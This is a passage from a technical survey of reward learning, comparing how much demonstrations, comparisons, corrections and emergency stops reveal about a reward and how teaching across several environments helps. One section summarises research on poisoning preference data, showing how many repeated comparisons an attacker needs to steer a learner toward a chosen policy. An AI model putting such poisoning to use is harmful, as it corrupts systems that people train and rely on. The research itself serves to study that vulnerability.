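The word "correction" has two meanings in this literature. Jeon and colleagues use it for a physical push on a robot arm. The learner infers that this push was at least as good as every other push the person could have made, which gives it many constraints. Larian and colleagues use it for feedback that gives only one constraint, and this matches what Jeon and colleagues call an improvement. Larian and colleagues' results for corrections therefore apply to this weaker kind.

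### What a stop tells the learner

The meaning of an emergency stop depends on what would have happened next. Suppose the teacher stops a robot in the top right cell just before it takes the shortcut, whose true return is −10.81. The robot would learn something different from this stop under each of three conventions.

| After the stop | True return of stopping | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
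| The robot waits for as many steps as the shortcut would have taken | −2.71 | w1 ≤ w0 |
| The robot waits forever | −10 | w1 ≤ 9.1w0 |
| The episode ends | −1 | w1 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ −0.9w0 |

Larian and colleagues define the halted trajectory as equal in length to the original, but in their proof they sum its features over an infinite wait. This difference can change whether the teacher should stop the robot. If grey were worth −3, the shortcut's return would be −4.51, so a perfect teacher would stop the robot if the wait were finite, as in the definition, but let it continue if the wait were infinite.

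*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses the third convention. The teacher sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best moment to end the episode, so one stop produces a constraint for every other moment the teacher could have picked. This suits tasks where the robot collects rewards along the way. But in the six-cell grid, where every step has a negative reward, a rational teacher would end even the perfect detour immediately.

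When the robot has to wait forever, a stop gives information that no demonstration can. A demonstration from the top right cell shows only that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white. Adding the stop raises this lower bound to 9.1 and cuts the remaining directions from 6.0% to 1.7%. Stops are much weaker on their own. All the possible stops in this grid together leave 39% of directions, because each shows that waiting on white is better than a route through grey, but none shows that white itself is undesirable.

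### Which type reveals the most

Larian and colleagues measured reward ambiguity for each feedback type in a grid with white and grey cells. They drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of one type, calculated how much of the disc of possible weights remained, and repeated this 100 times for each budget. At every budget, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge of the disc. Comparisons came close to demonstrations from about 15 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off with much more ambiguity.

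With unlimited feedback of a single type, the order changed to comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, then emergency stops. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their measurements up to 20 queries, comparisons were only catching up.

The five-state example is small enough to show why the order reverses. It has eight possible trajectories if they can start in any state. Gold is worth 2 and silver 1. The table shows what a learner could infer from every possible piece of feedback of each type.

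| Feedback type | What the learner can infer | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Silver is not negative, and gold is worth at least 1.23 times as much | 10.8% |
| Corrections | Silver is not negative, and gold is worth at least 1.11 times as much | 11.7% |
| Demonstrations | Gold is not negative, and is worth at least 1.11 times as much as silver | 36.7% |
| Emergency stops | Nothing | 100% |

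One demonstration from state 1 provides all the information that demonstrations can provide here, because they show only best trajectories, not how the worse ones rank among themselves. A comparison can show that going to the silver is better than going to the empty state 4, which rules out a negative value for silver. Corrections can show this too, since both routes start in state 1. Only a comparison can show that going from state 1 to the gold is better than starting on the silver, and this raises the ratio from 1.11 to 1.23.

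A perfect teacher never presses the stop button in this environment, because no state has a negative reward. But a learner could also draw conclusions when the teacher lets a robot continue, since doing nothing is one of the teacher's two options in Jeon and colleagues' model. If the learner treats doing nothing as a choice, it infers that neither metal is negative. That leaves 25% of directions, so feedback from the stop button would reveal more than demonstrations.

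The ranking of feedback types at small budgets isn't universal either. In the five-state example, one randomly chosen demonstration leaves 77% of directions possible on average, because three of the five states offer no real choice. One random comparison leaves 55%. In grids with lava, Larian and colleagues found that random stops taught more than random comparisons when the feedback was spread over many layouts. Stops happen just before the robot enters the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

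### Testing the three propositions

Larian and colleagues support the unlimited-feedback results with three propositions. According to these, the set of weights consistent with all comparisons is strictly smaller than the sets consistent with all demonstrations (Proposition 1), all corrections (Proposition 2) and all emergency stops (Proposition 3).

Most of this follows from the definitions. A demonstration ranks a best trajectory above others from the same start, and a comparison can rank any two trajectories. Comparisons can therefore provide every constraint that demonstrations can, so unlimited comparisons leave a set of possible reward functions no larger than the set left by unlimited demonstrations. By the same reasoning, unlimited corrections reveal at least as much as unlimited demonstrations.

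Proposition 1 fails when there are ties, because the set for comparisons includes only pairs in which one trajectory is strictly better. In the example with copper, silver and gold, the teacher can demonstrate taking copper and also taking silver, which shows that the two are equally valuable. Strict comparisons can't show this, so they leave 4.2% of the cube of possible weights, while demonstrations leave a flat slice with no volume. Allowing the answer "equally good" in comparisons would make the proposition hold.

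Whether the set is strictly smaller depends on an assumption in the paper's appendix. For each of the other types, at least one true ranking must not already follow from that type's constraints, and the weights that violate this ranking must have positive volume. This nearly assumes the conclusion. It also excludes the tie between copper and silver, since a flat slice has no volume.

In the proof of Proposition 1, the order of two suboptimal trajectories is left open because demonstrations never compare them. This inference requires the assumption. In the six-cell grid, no demonstration compares wasting two steps with wasting three, but the constraint w0 ≤ 0 determines their order. If a reward has only one feature, a single demonstration can fix the sign of its weight, and comparisons then add no information.

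The printed definition of corrections covers every pair of trajectories with the same start and omits the condition that the correction is better, so read literally it would require each trajectory to be at least as good as the other. The formula for emergency stops has the same omission. Even with the condition restored, corrections and comparisons differ only when a task has several start states. If every trajectory starts in the same place, a teacher can turn any comparison into a correction, so the two types reveal the same information. Larian and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark about when their assumption holds.

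Proposition 3 has a larger gap, because it requires the halted trajectory to be possible in the environment. Suppose a conveyor belt carries an agent from a plain cell into lava, and no action can prevent it. Only one trajectory is possible, so the teacher has nothing to compare. An emergency stop on the plain cell would still show that lava is bad, which would rule out half of the possible weights. Adding a separate room where the agent chooses between silver and gold satisfies the paper's assumption, but comparisons between possible trajectories still cannot show that lava is worse than nothing. This gap does not arise when the agent can stay put through an ordinary action, as it can next to a wall in the six-cell grid.

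Larian and colleagues explain the weakness of stops with a lemma showing that the constraint from a stop involves only features that appear on that trajectory. This matters when there are many features and each trajectory contains only a few. It can't explain the result in their two-colour grid, where any trajectory that visits both colours involves every feature. The better explanation there is that different stops tend to repeat the same kind of constraint.

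### Random comparisons and chosen ones

The 15 or so comparisons needed to come close to demonstrations were chosen at random, and a teacher who knows the reward can choose far better ones. With two features, each comparison cuts the plane along a line through the origin, leaving a wedge with at most two edges. If the environment has finitely many trajectories, each edge comes from a particular comparison, so at most two comparisons are enough to convey everything that comparisons can.

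In the five-state example, these are "going to the silver is better than going to the empty state" and "going to the gold from state 1 is better than starting on the silver". The eight trajectories form 28 pairs, and only one pair establishes the ratio of 1.23. After 20 random comparisons, there is a 48% chance that this pair has not come up. Missing it does little harm here, because two other pairs establish a ratio of 1.11.

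With more features, the teacher can find the necessary comparisons by removing redundant constraints, as SCOT does. After that there is no set-cover problem to solve, because each comparison provides only one constraint and the teacher has to show a comparison for each remaining constraint.

A teacher who only wants zero policy loss may need fewer comparisons than that, but still needs at least d, the number of features, if all directions of the reward matter to the policy. With fewer than d comparisons, there is always some weight vector u for which every comparison is a tie. Both u and −u then remain possible, and because they reverse every preference, the teacher's policy is suboptimal under at least one of them. One long demonstration could cover all the constraints in the same environment. This is the main advantage of demonstrations, and it grows with the number of features.

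### How precisely the learner needs to know the reward

Reward ambiguity measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about the reward, much of which may not affect its behaviour. The constraints that Brown and colleagues use to verify a robot's values never rank two poor actions against each other. Weights strictly inside the policy's behavioural equivalence class (BEC) already give zero loss in this environment, so further comparisons cannot reduce the loss.

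In the six-cell grid, comparisons can go well beyond this point. The shortcut from the top right cell returns −10.81. A route that stays on white cells forever except for one visit to grey returns −10.89 if the visit comes at step 22, slightly worse than the shortcut, and −10.80 if it comes at step 23, slightly better. These two comparisons show that grey is between 9.98 and 10.10 times as bad as white. They leave 0.017% of directions, whereas all possible demonstrations leave 6.0%. This precision is unnecessary in this grid, because the teacher's policy is optimal at any ratio above 2.539.

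A person could hardly answer such questions either. At β = 1, a teacher would rank the shortcut and the step-23 route correctly only 50.3% of the time. A wrong answer would permanently mislead a half-space learner.

Some comparisons of suboptimal trajectories do help the learner behave well, because they move its weights away from the edges of the BEC. Demonstrations alone leave both edges possible in this grid, (−1, −2.539) and (0, −1), where ties can lead the learner astray. Two easy comparisons exclude them:

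- The detour with one wasted step is better than the shortcut (−4.69 against −10.81), so grey is at least 3.20 times as bad as white.
- The shortcut is better than wasting one step, visiting grey and then wandering on white forever (−10.81 against −17.29), so grey is at most 82 times as bad as white.

At β = 1, a teacher would answer each of these correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Any nonzero weights that satisfy both constraints lie strictly inside the BEC and give zero loss, however the learner breaks ties. The constraints leave 4.6% of directions, only slightly less than the 6.0% left by demonstrations, so volume alone barely reflects this benefit.

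Experiments with learned rewards also suggest that a more accurate reward doesn't always produce better behaviour. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six feedback types in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. For each type, they trained neural networks to predict the reward from 10,000 pieces of feedback, then trained agents on the predicted reward. They found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agent performed. For a simulated humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward poorly but led to nearly expert performance. For a four-legged robot, the match was good but the agent performed poorly.

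Other feedback types matched or beat comparisons in these environments. Descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations, generally produced the best results, though demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Metz and colleagues turned each demonstration into a single comparison with random behaviour, so demonstrations could no longer provide many constraints at once. The feedback was also sampled, not chosen by a teacher. The results are evidence against treating comparisons as the default, but they don't test the order that Larian and colleagues found.

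Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards learned from all six feedback types. The combined reward matched the best single type for one running robot, but for a walking robot it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Adding another type of feedback from a perfect teacher can't enlarge the generalized BEC, but averaging separately trained networks has no such guarantee of avoiding a worse result.

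### Teaching with copies of one comparison

The minimum of d comparisons applies to a learner that accepts any weights consistent with its constraints. A learner with a more definite rule for choosing weights may need only one distinct comparison. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many preferences it takes to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. The teacher in that paper is an attacker, but an honest teacher faces the same mathematical problem.

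Their learner fits weights by logistic regression, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² that favours small weights, and then follows the policy that maximises the fitted reward. Suppose the teacher wants it to learn target weights w. The teacher shows n copies of a pair whose difference in features points exactly along w, and whose difference in return under w is c. The learner settles on w when

n × c/(1 + e^c) = λ‖w‖².

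The fraction c/(1 + e^c) is at most about 0.278, so the teacher needs at least λ‖w‖²/0.278 copies, rounded up. For weights of (1, 2) and λ = 1, that is 18 copies. Doubling the target weights quadruples the number before rounding. If the learner already has other preference data, Nika and colleagues' upper bound also grows in proportion to the size of that data set.

Repetition works here because each copy moves the weights further from zero. A half-space learner learns nothing from copies after the first, so half of all directions remain possible however many it sees.

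Nika and colleagues assume that the teacher can produce a pair with any difference in features. That may be reasonable for generated text, but it isn't in a small environment such as the five-state example, where no two trajectories have features that differ in the direction (1, 2). The teacher can avoid this problem by aiming for different weights with the same optimal policy. From state 2, one comparison between going to the gold and going to the empty state gives gold a positive weight and leaves silver at zero. The learner then behaves optimally, although it has learned nothing about silver.

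### Costs, mistakes and the choice of type

Demonstrations and comparisons usually take different amounts of effort, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the teacher's effort when both are used. Driving a robot arm through a task, for example, takes more effort than choosing between two videos. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes in its survey of related work that richer feedback can speed up learning but demands more mental effort from the person giving it.

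In the six-cell grid, one demonstration replaces roughly two comparisons, so it is worth giving if it takes less than twice the effort of a comparison. With eight features, a teacher needs at least eight comparisons to guarantee zero loss using comparisons alone. Each demonstration could then take much more effort than a comparison, and teaching by demonstration could still take less effort overall.

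Most research on choosing between feedback types concerns a learner that decides what to ask. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a robot should collect demonstrations first and ask for comparisons afterwards. The robot chooses the comparisons, so it can use them to resolve what the demonstrations left uncertain, but it doesn't choose the demonstrations, so waiting cannot make them more useful. It stops asking when the expected benefit of another question is less than its cost.

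Bıyık and colleagues note that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. Mirenzi and Admoni's analysis showed that this limit applies to questions a learner asks, not to examples a teacher chooses. The pair of comparisons that fixed the value of grey to within about 1% ruled out all but 0.017% of directions, which provided 12.5 bits. Bıyık and colleagues also warn against questions that only a machine could answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, so their robot favours questions that the person can answer with confidence.

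Jeon and colleagues had the learner consider demonstrations and comparisons at each step and ask for whichever would leave the smaller set of possible rewards. They used four 25-by-25 training grids with three colour features, tested the result on four other grids, and averaged over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were best later. Using both types led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone.

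*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) added corrections and yes-or-no judgements of a single trajectory to the feedback types a robot can request. When all types carried the same penalty, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a task where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 of its 20 queries and comparisons in the rest. Choosing the type at each step gave better results on average than using any one type throughout, or than always taking three demonstrations before comparisons. The advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same state, so that a second demonstration would be almost identical to the first.

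Fitzgerald and colleagues then set illustrative costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a judgement. With these costs, the robot asked for more judgements. But their formula divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration costs four times as much as a judgement, but the logarithm of its cost is only 1.86 times as large. The robot would therefore ask for a demonstration that carried three times as much information as a judgement, even though four judgements would provide more information for the same total cost.

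All their feedback came from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that mistakes can change which feedback type is best, even when the teacher is equally reliable at all of them. In their simulated grids, demonstrations were more informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low and the teacher often chose badly. They also found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. The probability that the learner's model gives to a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The half-space constraints in this section take β to infinity, the largest possible overestimate for a real person.

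A learner can also get information from which type of feedback the teacher chooses. Suppose a robot is heading for lava, and a person can either correct its route or turn it off. If the person turns it off, a robot that considers both options can infer that even the best available correction would have been worse. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that a learner that made this inference had lower regret than one that interpreted only the stop and ignored the choice of type. The benefit grew as the simulated person chose between types more carefully. When the person chose the type at random, assuming the choice was deliberate increased regret. A learner that expects to be taught can make a similar mistake when the person is only doing the task.

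## What one environment cannot reveal

If the true weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −10) and the learner has inferred (−1, −3), it takes the detour just as the teacher would, so its policy loss is zero. In a larger grid, suppose the shortcut through grey still takes two moves but the detour takes eight. The detour's true return is −6.13 and the shortcut's is −10.81. But the same learner values the shortcut at −4.51, so it takes the shortcut and loses 4.68.

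Ambiguity strictly inside the BEC is harmless if the learner stays in the environment where it was taught, but it can lead to poor decisions elsewhere. In this example, more feedback from the small grid would have solved the problem, because two comparisons there can determine the value of grey to within about 1%. In the larger grid, the learner needs to know only that grey is at least 4.80 times as bad as white. Other ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the teacher gives in one environment.

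### Directions that an environment never tests

Larian and colleagues prove a theorem about this stubborn kind of ambiguity. It concerns two environments with the same features and the same true weights w*. Suppose that some difference in feature counts between two trajectories in environment 2 is not a combination of the differences available in environment 1. Then some other weights fit all possible feedback from environment 1 but conflict with feedback from environment 2. The proof has three steps:

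1. Take such a difference z from environment 2 and subtract the part of it that combinations of environment 1's differences can reproduce. The remainder, u, is not zero, and u·d = 0 for every difference d in environment 1.
2. Consider the weights w* + εu. For every pair of trajectories in environment 1, (w* + εu)·d = w*·d. Both sets of weights therefore give the same differences in return there, and no feedback can distinguish them.
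3. In environment 2, find a pair whose difference d satisfies w*·d ≥ 0 and u·d < 0, reversing the sign of u if necessary. The weights w* + εu reverse the teacher's preference as soon as ε exceeds w*·d / |u·d|.

For example, suppose an agent opens one box, which ends the episode. In environment 1, each box contains nothing, silver, or both gold and lead. The true weights for silver, gold and lead are (1, 3, −1), so a box with gold and lead is worth 2. Gold and lead always come together, so the teacher can reveal only their total value. With u = (0, −1, 1) and ε = 2.5, the alternative weights are (1, 0.5, 1.5), which give every box the same value as the true weights do.

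Environment 2 offers a choice between silver and gold without lead. The teacher takes the gold and gets a return of 3. A learner with the alternative weights takes the silver and loses 2. A noisy teacher would not help in environment 1, because the teacher's mistakes also depend only on differences in return.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) had already made the central argument for a single fixed environment, which is that a learner may never recover the reward along a direction if every policy has the same feature counts along it. Larian and colleagues add the second environment, in which the missing information matters.

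Larian and colleagues' theorem establishes a reversed preference, but the reversal need not cause any loss. The two trajectories may start in different places, so that the agent never has to choose between them, or both may be poor. A loss is possible if two trajectories from the same start have different counts along u and the teacher has a single best trajectory from that start. The best trajectory cannot have both the largest and the smallest count along u, so adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of u makes the learner prefer another.

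The reversal in the box example also requires ε to be greater than 2, which makes lead worth more than 1. A learner that already knew lead was undesirable would keep ε below 1, value gold at more than 2 and choose correctly. The proof, like Larian and colleagues' proposition on emergency stops, does not cover stops that hold an agent where it could not otherwise stay.

### A missing direction or a wider cone

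Larian and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two small grids of white and grey cells. Every reward that fits the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but not the other way round. Teaching in the first grid therefore prepares a learner for both, while teaching only in the second may not.

This shows that one grid leaves a wider cone of possible weights, which can happen even when no direction is missing. With two features, a direction is missing only if all the differences in feature counts lie on one line. If both colours appear on ordinary cells, an agent can linger on white, on grey or finish the episode, and the differences between the feature counts of those trajectories span the plane. The theorem would then not apply to the pair, and comparisons in the second grid could narrow the cone, as they did in the six-cell grid.

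To check that layout also had an effect beyond these two grids, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 two-by-three layouts, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five. For each layout, they calculated the weights that fit all the optimal demonstrations. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region. They report no average sizes, and because they used only demonstrations, the results do not show how much ambiguity other feedback could remove.

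A few of these layouts may have a missing direction. Suppose the cell that ends the episode is the only grey one and its reward counts once, as in the six-cell grid. With γ = 0.9, a trajectory that finishes after n moves has a white count of 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and a grey count of 0.9ⁿ. The white count plus ten times the grey count is always 10, even if the agent never finishes. Adding any multiple of (1, 10) to the weights therefore changes every return by the same amount, so the teacher cannot reveal that part of the reward. If the end cell's position was uniformly random, about 13 of the 200 layouts would have an end cell with a unique colour.

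### What unlimited feedback leaves hidden

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which changes to a reward function would leave unlimited data of a given type unchanged. They allow a separate reward for every transition from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. Such a reward function can vary in more ways than one built from a short list of features, so more of it can remain hidden.

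Demonstrations in one environment often cannot reveal potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. These added terms can mislead a learner that has the wrong discount factor. Redistribution also often stays hidden. It raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another, while keeping the action's average reward constant. Noisy choices in the table follow the softmax formula with a known β.

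| Unlimited feedback | Changes to the reward that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations of every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy demonstrations in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling, shaping with equal potential at all start states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
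| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all start states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Perfect comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, more |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only changes to impossible transitions |

Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones because their frequency depends on how much better one option is. A perfect teacher picks gold over silver whether gold is worth 0.1 more or 10 more. With β = 1, a noisy teacher picks gold 52.5% of the time in the first case and 99.995% in the second. If the learner sees gold chosen with frequency f, it can calculate the gap in value as log(f/(1 − f))/β.

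This works only if the teacher's error rate depends on the size of the gap. A teacher that picked the worse metal 10% of the time, whatever the gap, would reveal nothing about how large the gap is. The learner may also need a very large amount of data. With a gap of 10, the teacher picks the worse metal about once in 22,000 choices, so a learner that has seen a few hundred choices can infer only that the gap is large.

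Perfect comparisons can even fail to teach good behaviour in the environment where the teacher gives them. Suppose an agent can take silver, worth 1, or gamble on an even chance of gold or nothing. Comparisons show that gold beats silver and silver beats nothing. The agent should gamble if gold is worth 3 but not if it is worth 1.5, and the comparisons fit both values. A single demonstration would show the right choice. Larian and colleagues' result, that comparisons can provide every constraint that demonstrations can, therefore holds only if the environment is deterministic or the comparisons are between probability distributions over outcomes. Their experiments used deterministic environments.

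Demonstrations in one environment are mostly sufficient for a learner that acts only in the environment where it was taught. Skalse and Abate show that unlimited noisy demonstrations let a learner correctly rank all policies in that environment if it models the noise correctly. Perfect demonstrations are enough to identify the optimal policies.

Neither guarantee carries over to other dynamics. Suppose a button opens door A or door B with equal probability, and the agent gets a reward of 4 for A and nothing for B. As with gold and lead, the environment combines the two rewards, so demonstrations reveal only their average, 2. A learner could equally believe that B is worth 4 and A nothing. If a repair makes the button always open A, pressing it is worth 4, but that learner thinks it is worth 0.

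Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If the learner cannot detect redistribution, the reward it learns may give an action any average value wherever the dynamics change, even if that reward fits the training data perfectly. The theorem depends on allowing a separate reward for each next state. They note that redistribution disappears when the reward cannot depend on the next state, so the theorem is too pessimistic for a learner with a few shared features.

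### How much a second environment adds

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, noisy demonstrations leave exactly one free number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for a teacher that trades reward against keeping its actions random. Every reward that explains such a teacher's policy π has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

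Here λ is the weight the teacher gives to randomness, and v(s) can be any number for each state. The choice of v makes no difference in the environment where the learner observed π, but it can matter in other environments because the expectation E[v(s′)] depends on how actions change the state.

A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own unknown v. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair. Cao and colleagues show that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

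Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for "differ enough". With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the equations can never fix all of them because adding a constant to the reward does not affect behaviour. The learner can identify the reward up to that constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent (the rank of their matrix). In 100 trials with random dynamics, 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible.

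Adding environments does not help the learner infer rewards for things the agent never influences. If the agent cannot affect the weather, a bonus for every sunny day changes no decision, so demonstrations cannot show whether the teacher values sunshine. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give an exact test for a weaker goal, which is that every reward that fits the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new one. In a grid with random wind, the reward never became identifiable, but after four different wind distributions a fifth added no information, and the learner could act optimally under unseen winds.

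A reward is easier to identify when it depends on only a few known features. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the two-environment test gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required for identification. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the learner could recover the weights exactly.

These results require the teacher's full noisy policy, but varying the environment also helps when the teacher is perfect. In the five-state example, gold is worth twice as much as silver. With γ = 0.9, demonstrations show only that gold is worth at least 1.11 times as much. With γ = 0.6, the teacher still chooses gold, which raises the minimum to 1.67. With γ = 0.4, it chooses the nearer silver, which shows that gold is worth at most 2.5 times as much. Changing the discount factor on the same map helps because it changes how much a distant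 reward is worth relative to a near one.

### Hierarchical set-cover teaching

Larian and colleagues' extension of SCOT to several environments and feedback types, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), works as follows:

1. List the constraints that the available feedback could establish in each training environment, and combine the lists.
2. Pick the environment that could supply the most constraints not yet covered. Repeat until the chosen environments could supply the whole list.
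3. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints. Repeat until none remain.

HSCOT prioritizes using few environments. Suppose layout A could supply all six constraints through six separate comparisons, while layouts B and C each have one demonstration that covers a different three. HSCOT picks A and gives six comparisons, although two demonstrations would be enough. This is sensible if setting up another environment takes much more effort than giving feedback, but wasteful if a simulator can load one instantly.

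Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on six-by-six grids and on a set of small maps with lava. They generated 50 environments of each kind with the same true weights, held out 10 and taught the learner in the others. The learner estimated the weights with a maximum-margin IRL method. They repeated the procedure, including generating the environments, with 10 random seeds. The baseline used the same amount of feedback, drawn uniformly at random across the training environments.

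HSCOT's learner had zero regret in the held-out grids for every feedback type and close to zero on the held-out lava maps. The baseline's learner had higher regret in every case. The table shows the average number of environments each method used.

| Feedback | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, uniform | Lava maps, HSCOT | Lava maps, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
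| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The baseline used more environments and still taught less, so variety alone does not explain HSCOT's success. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing good environments from the benefit of choosing good feedback within them. A comparison with SCOT in one environment would have tested directly whether multiple environments were necessary. Running ordinary set cover on all the feedback at once would have tested whether the hierarchy helps.

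The table also suggests that the budgets were small. If the baseline picked each environment independently from the 40 available, it would need about eight comparisons to reach 7.2 different environments on average. Each comparison establishes only one constraint, so eight can cover the whole list only if it has about eight constraints. The implementation probably removed redundant constraints, as SCOT does, although the paper's definition of the list removes only duplicates.

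Larian and colleagues also report that HSCOT covered every constraint, but the algorithm runs until it has done so. When HSCOT uses only stops, this presumably means every constraint that stops can establish, since Larian and colleagues argue elsewhere that stops cannot provide everything comparisons can. A set of maps in the appendix, showing HSCOT's results in all 50 lava environments, supports this. Average regret is 0 for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections but 0.188 for stops. That is small compared with the penalty of 8 for a step in lava, but regret is above 0 in many of the environments, including some used for teaching.

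The held-out environments came from the same distribution as the training ones, so they are a reasonable test of generalisation to similar layouts. But HSCOT can cover only constraints that arise somewhere in its training set. If gold and lead appeared together in all 40 training environments, HSCOT would cover every constraint from those environments and still leave gold's separate value unknown.

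### Testing one environment against several

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) compares its method with learning from a single environment, which the HSCOT experiment did not do. In this method the learner picks the environments, since it does not yet know the reward. It looks for the environment where it expects its best policy to lose the most, given the rewards it still considers plausible, and asks an expert to demonstrate there.

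The first test used a maze with three goals and patches of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the other two. When the learner could move obstacles, it located all three goals and the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Randomly placed obstacles were much less useful and sometimes made the maze impossible to solve.

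They also tested a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method received 50 expert trajectories, either all from one environment or spread over several. The table shows how well policies trained on the learned reward performed in 10 new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by the learner |
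|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Half-cheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

For the hopper and the half-cheetah, randomly varied environments improved learning as much as carefully chosen ones. In the continuous maze, random environments hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from choosing them carefully. The averages come from only 5 to 10 runs, with standard errors of up to 13 points, so the smaller differences are unreliable. In the continuous maze, giving the single-environment learner more trajectories did not significantly improve its performance, which is consistent with the remaining ambiguity coming from the environment rather than from a shortage of data.

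Learning a reward was not always the best approach. For the swimmer, a method that copied the expert's actions scored 130 in the new environments because the expert's movements still worked after the physics changed.

### What counts as a single environment

Under the formal definition, a single environment can contain many separate layouts. Any collection of layouts with the same actions, features and discount factor forms a single MDP if their states are kept separate and each episode begins in one of them. Kamalaruban and colleagues' driving test worked this way, with 40 separate roads in one environment.

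SCOT can run on such a combined environment without modification. Its list then includes the constraints from every layout, so its guarantee covers all of them. HSCOT mainly adds a preference for using few layouts. Teaching in one environment is therefore a restriction only when the layouts and dynamics available to the teacher are less varied than those the learner will face.

Combining layouts into one environment can even reveal more than teaching in each separately. Suppose one room contains only silver and another only gold, with no choices in either. A learner can infer nothing about the metals from feedback within either room. In the combined environment, a teacher can say whether a trajectory from the silver room is better than one from the gold room. HSCOT never makes such comparisons because it keeps each piece of feedback within one environment.

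The environment can also change when another agent in it behaves differently. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner that works with a person towards a shared reward that the learner does not know. When the learner commits to a new policy, the person's actions have different consequences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that choosing a policy therefore amounts to designing an environment. Larian and colleagues nonetheless class this work as teaching in a single environment.

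Amin and colleagues instead keep the dynamics fixed and vary the task. A person has a hidden reward θ(s) between −1 and 1 for each state, and each task adds a known reward R(s). In every state but one, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0.

If the hidden reward θ(s) is 0.3, the person stays when R is 0, leaves when R is −0.5 and stays when R is −0.25. The learner now knows that θ(s) is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the interval, so ten tasks reduce its width from 2 to about 0.002. The learner can do this for all states at once, so the number of tasks does not grow with the number of states. The map never changes, but the learner can measure the hidden reward by comparing it with the known payments.

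A learner can also do well without identifying the reward. Amin and colleagues consider a sequence of tasks that someone else chooses, perhaps to be as unhelpful as possible. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates only if that policy loses more than ε. Each mistake rules out part of the remaining space of rewards, so with d features the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

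mistakes, however long the sequence. For eight features and ε = 0.1 the bound is about 680. If the same task keeps returning, the learner can copy the demonstration and never discover the rest of the reward. It may then make another mistake when a new task first depends on the missing part.
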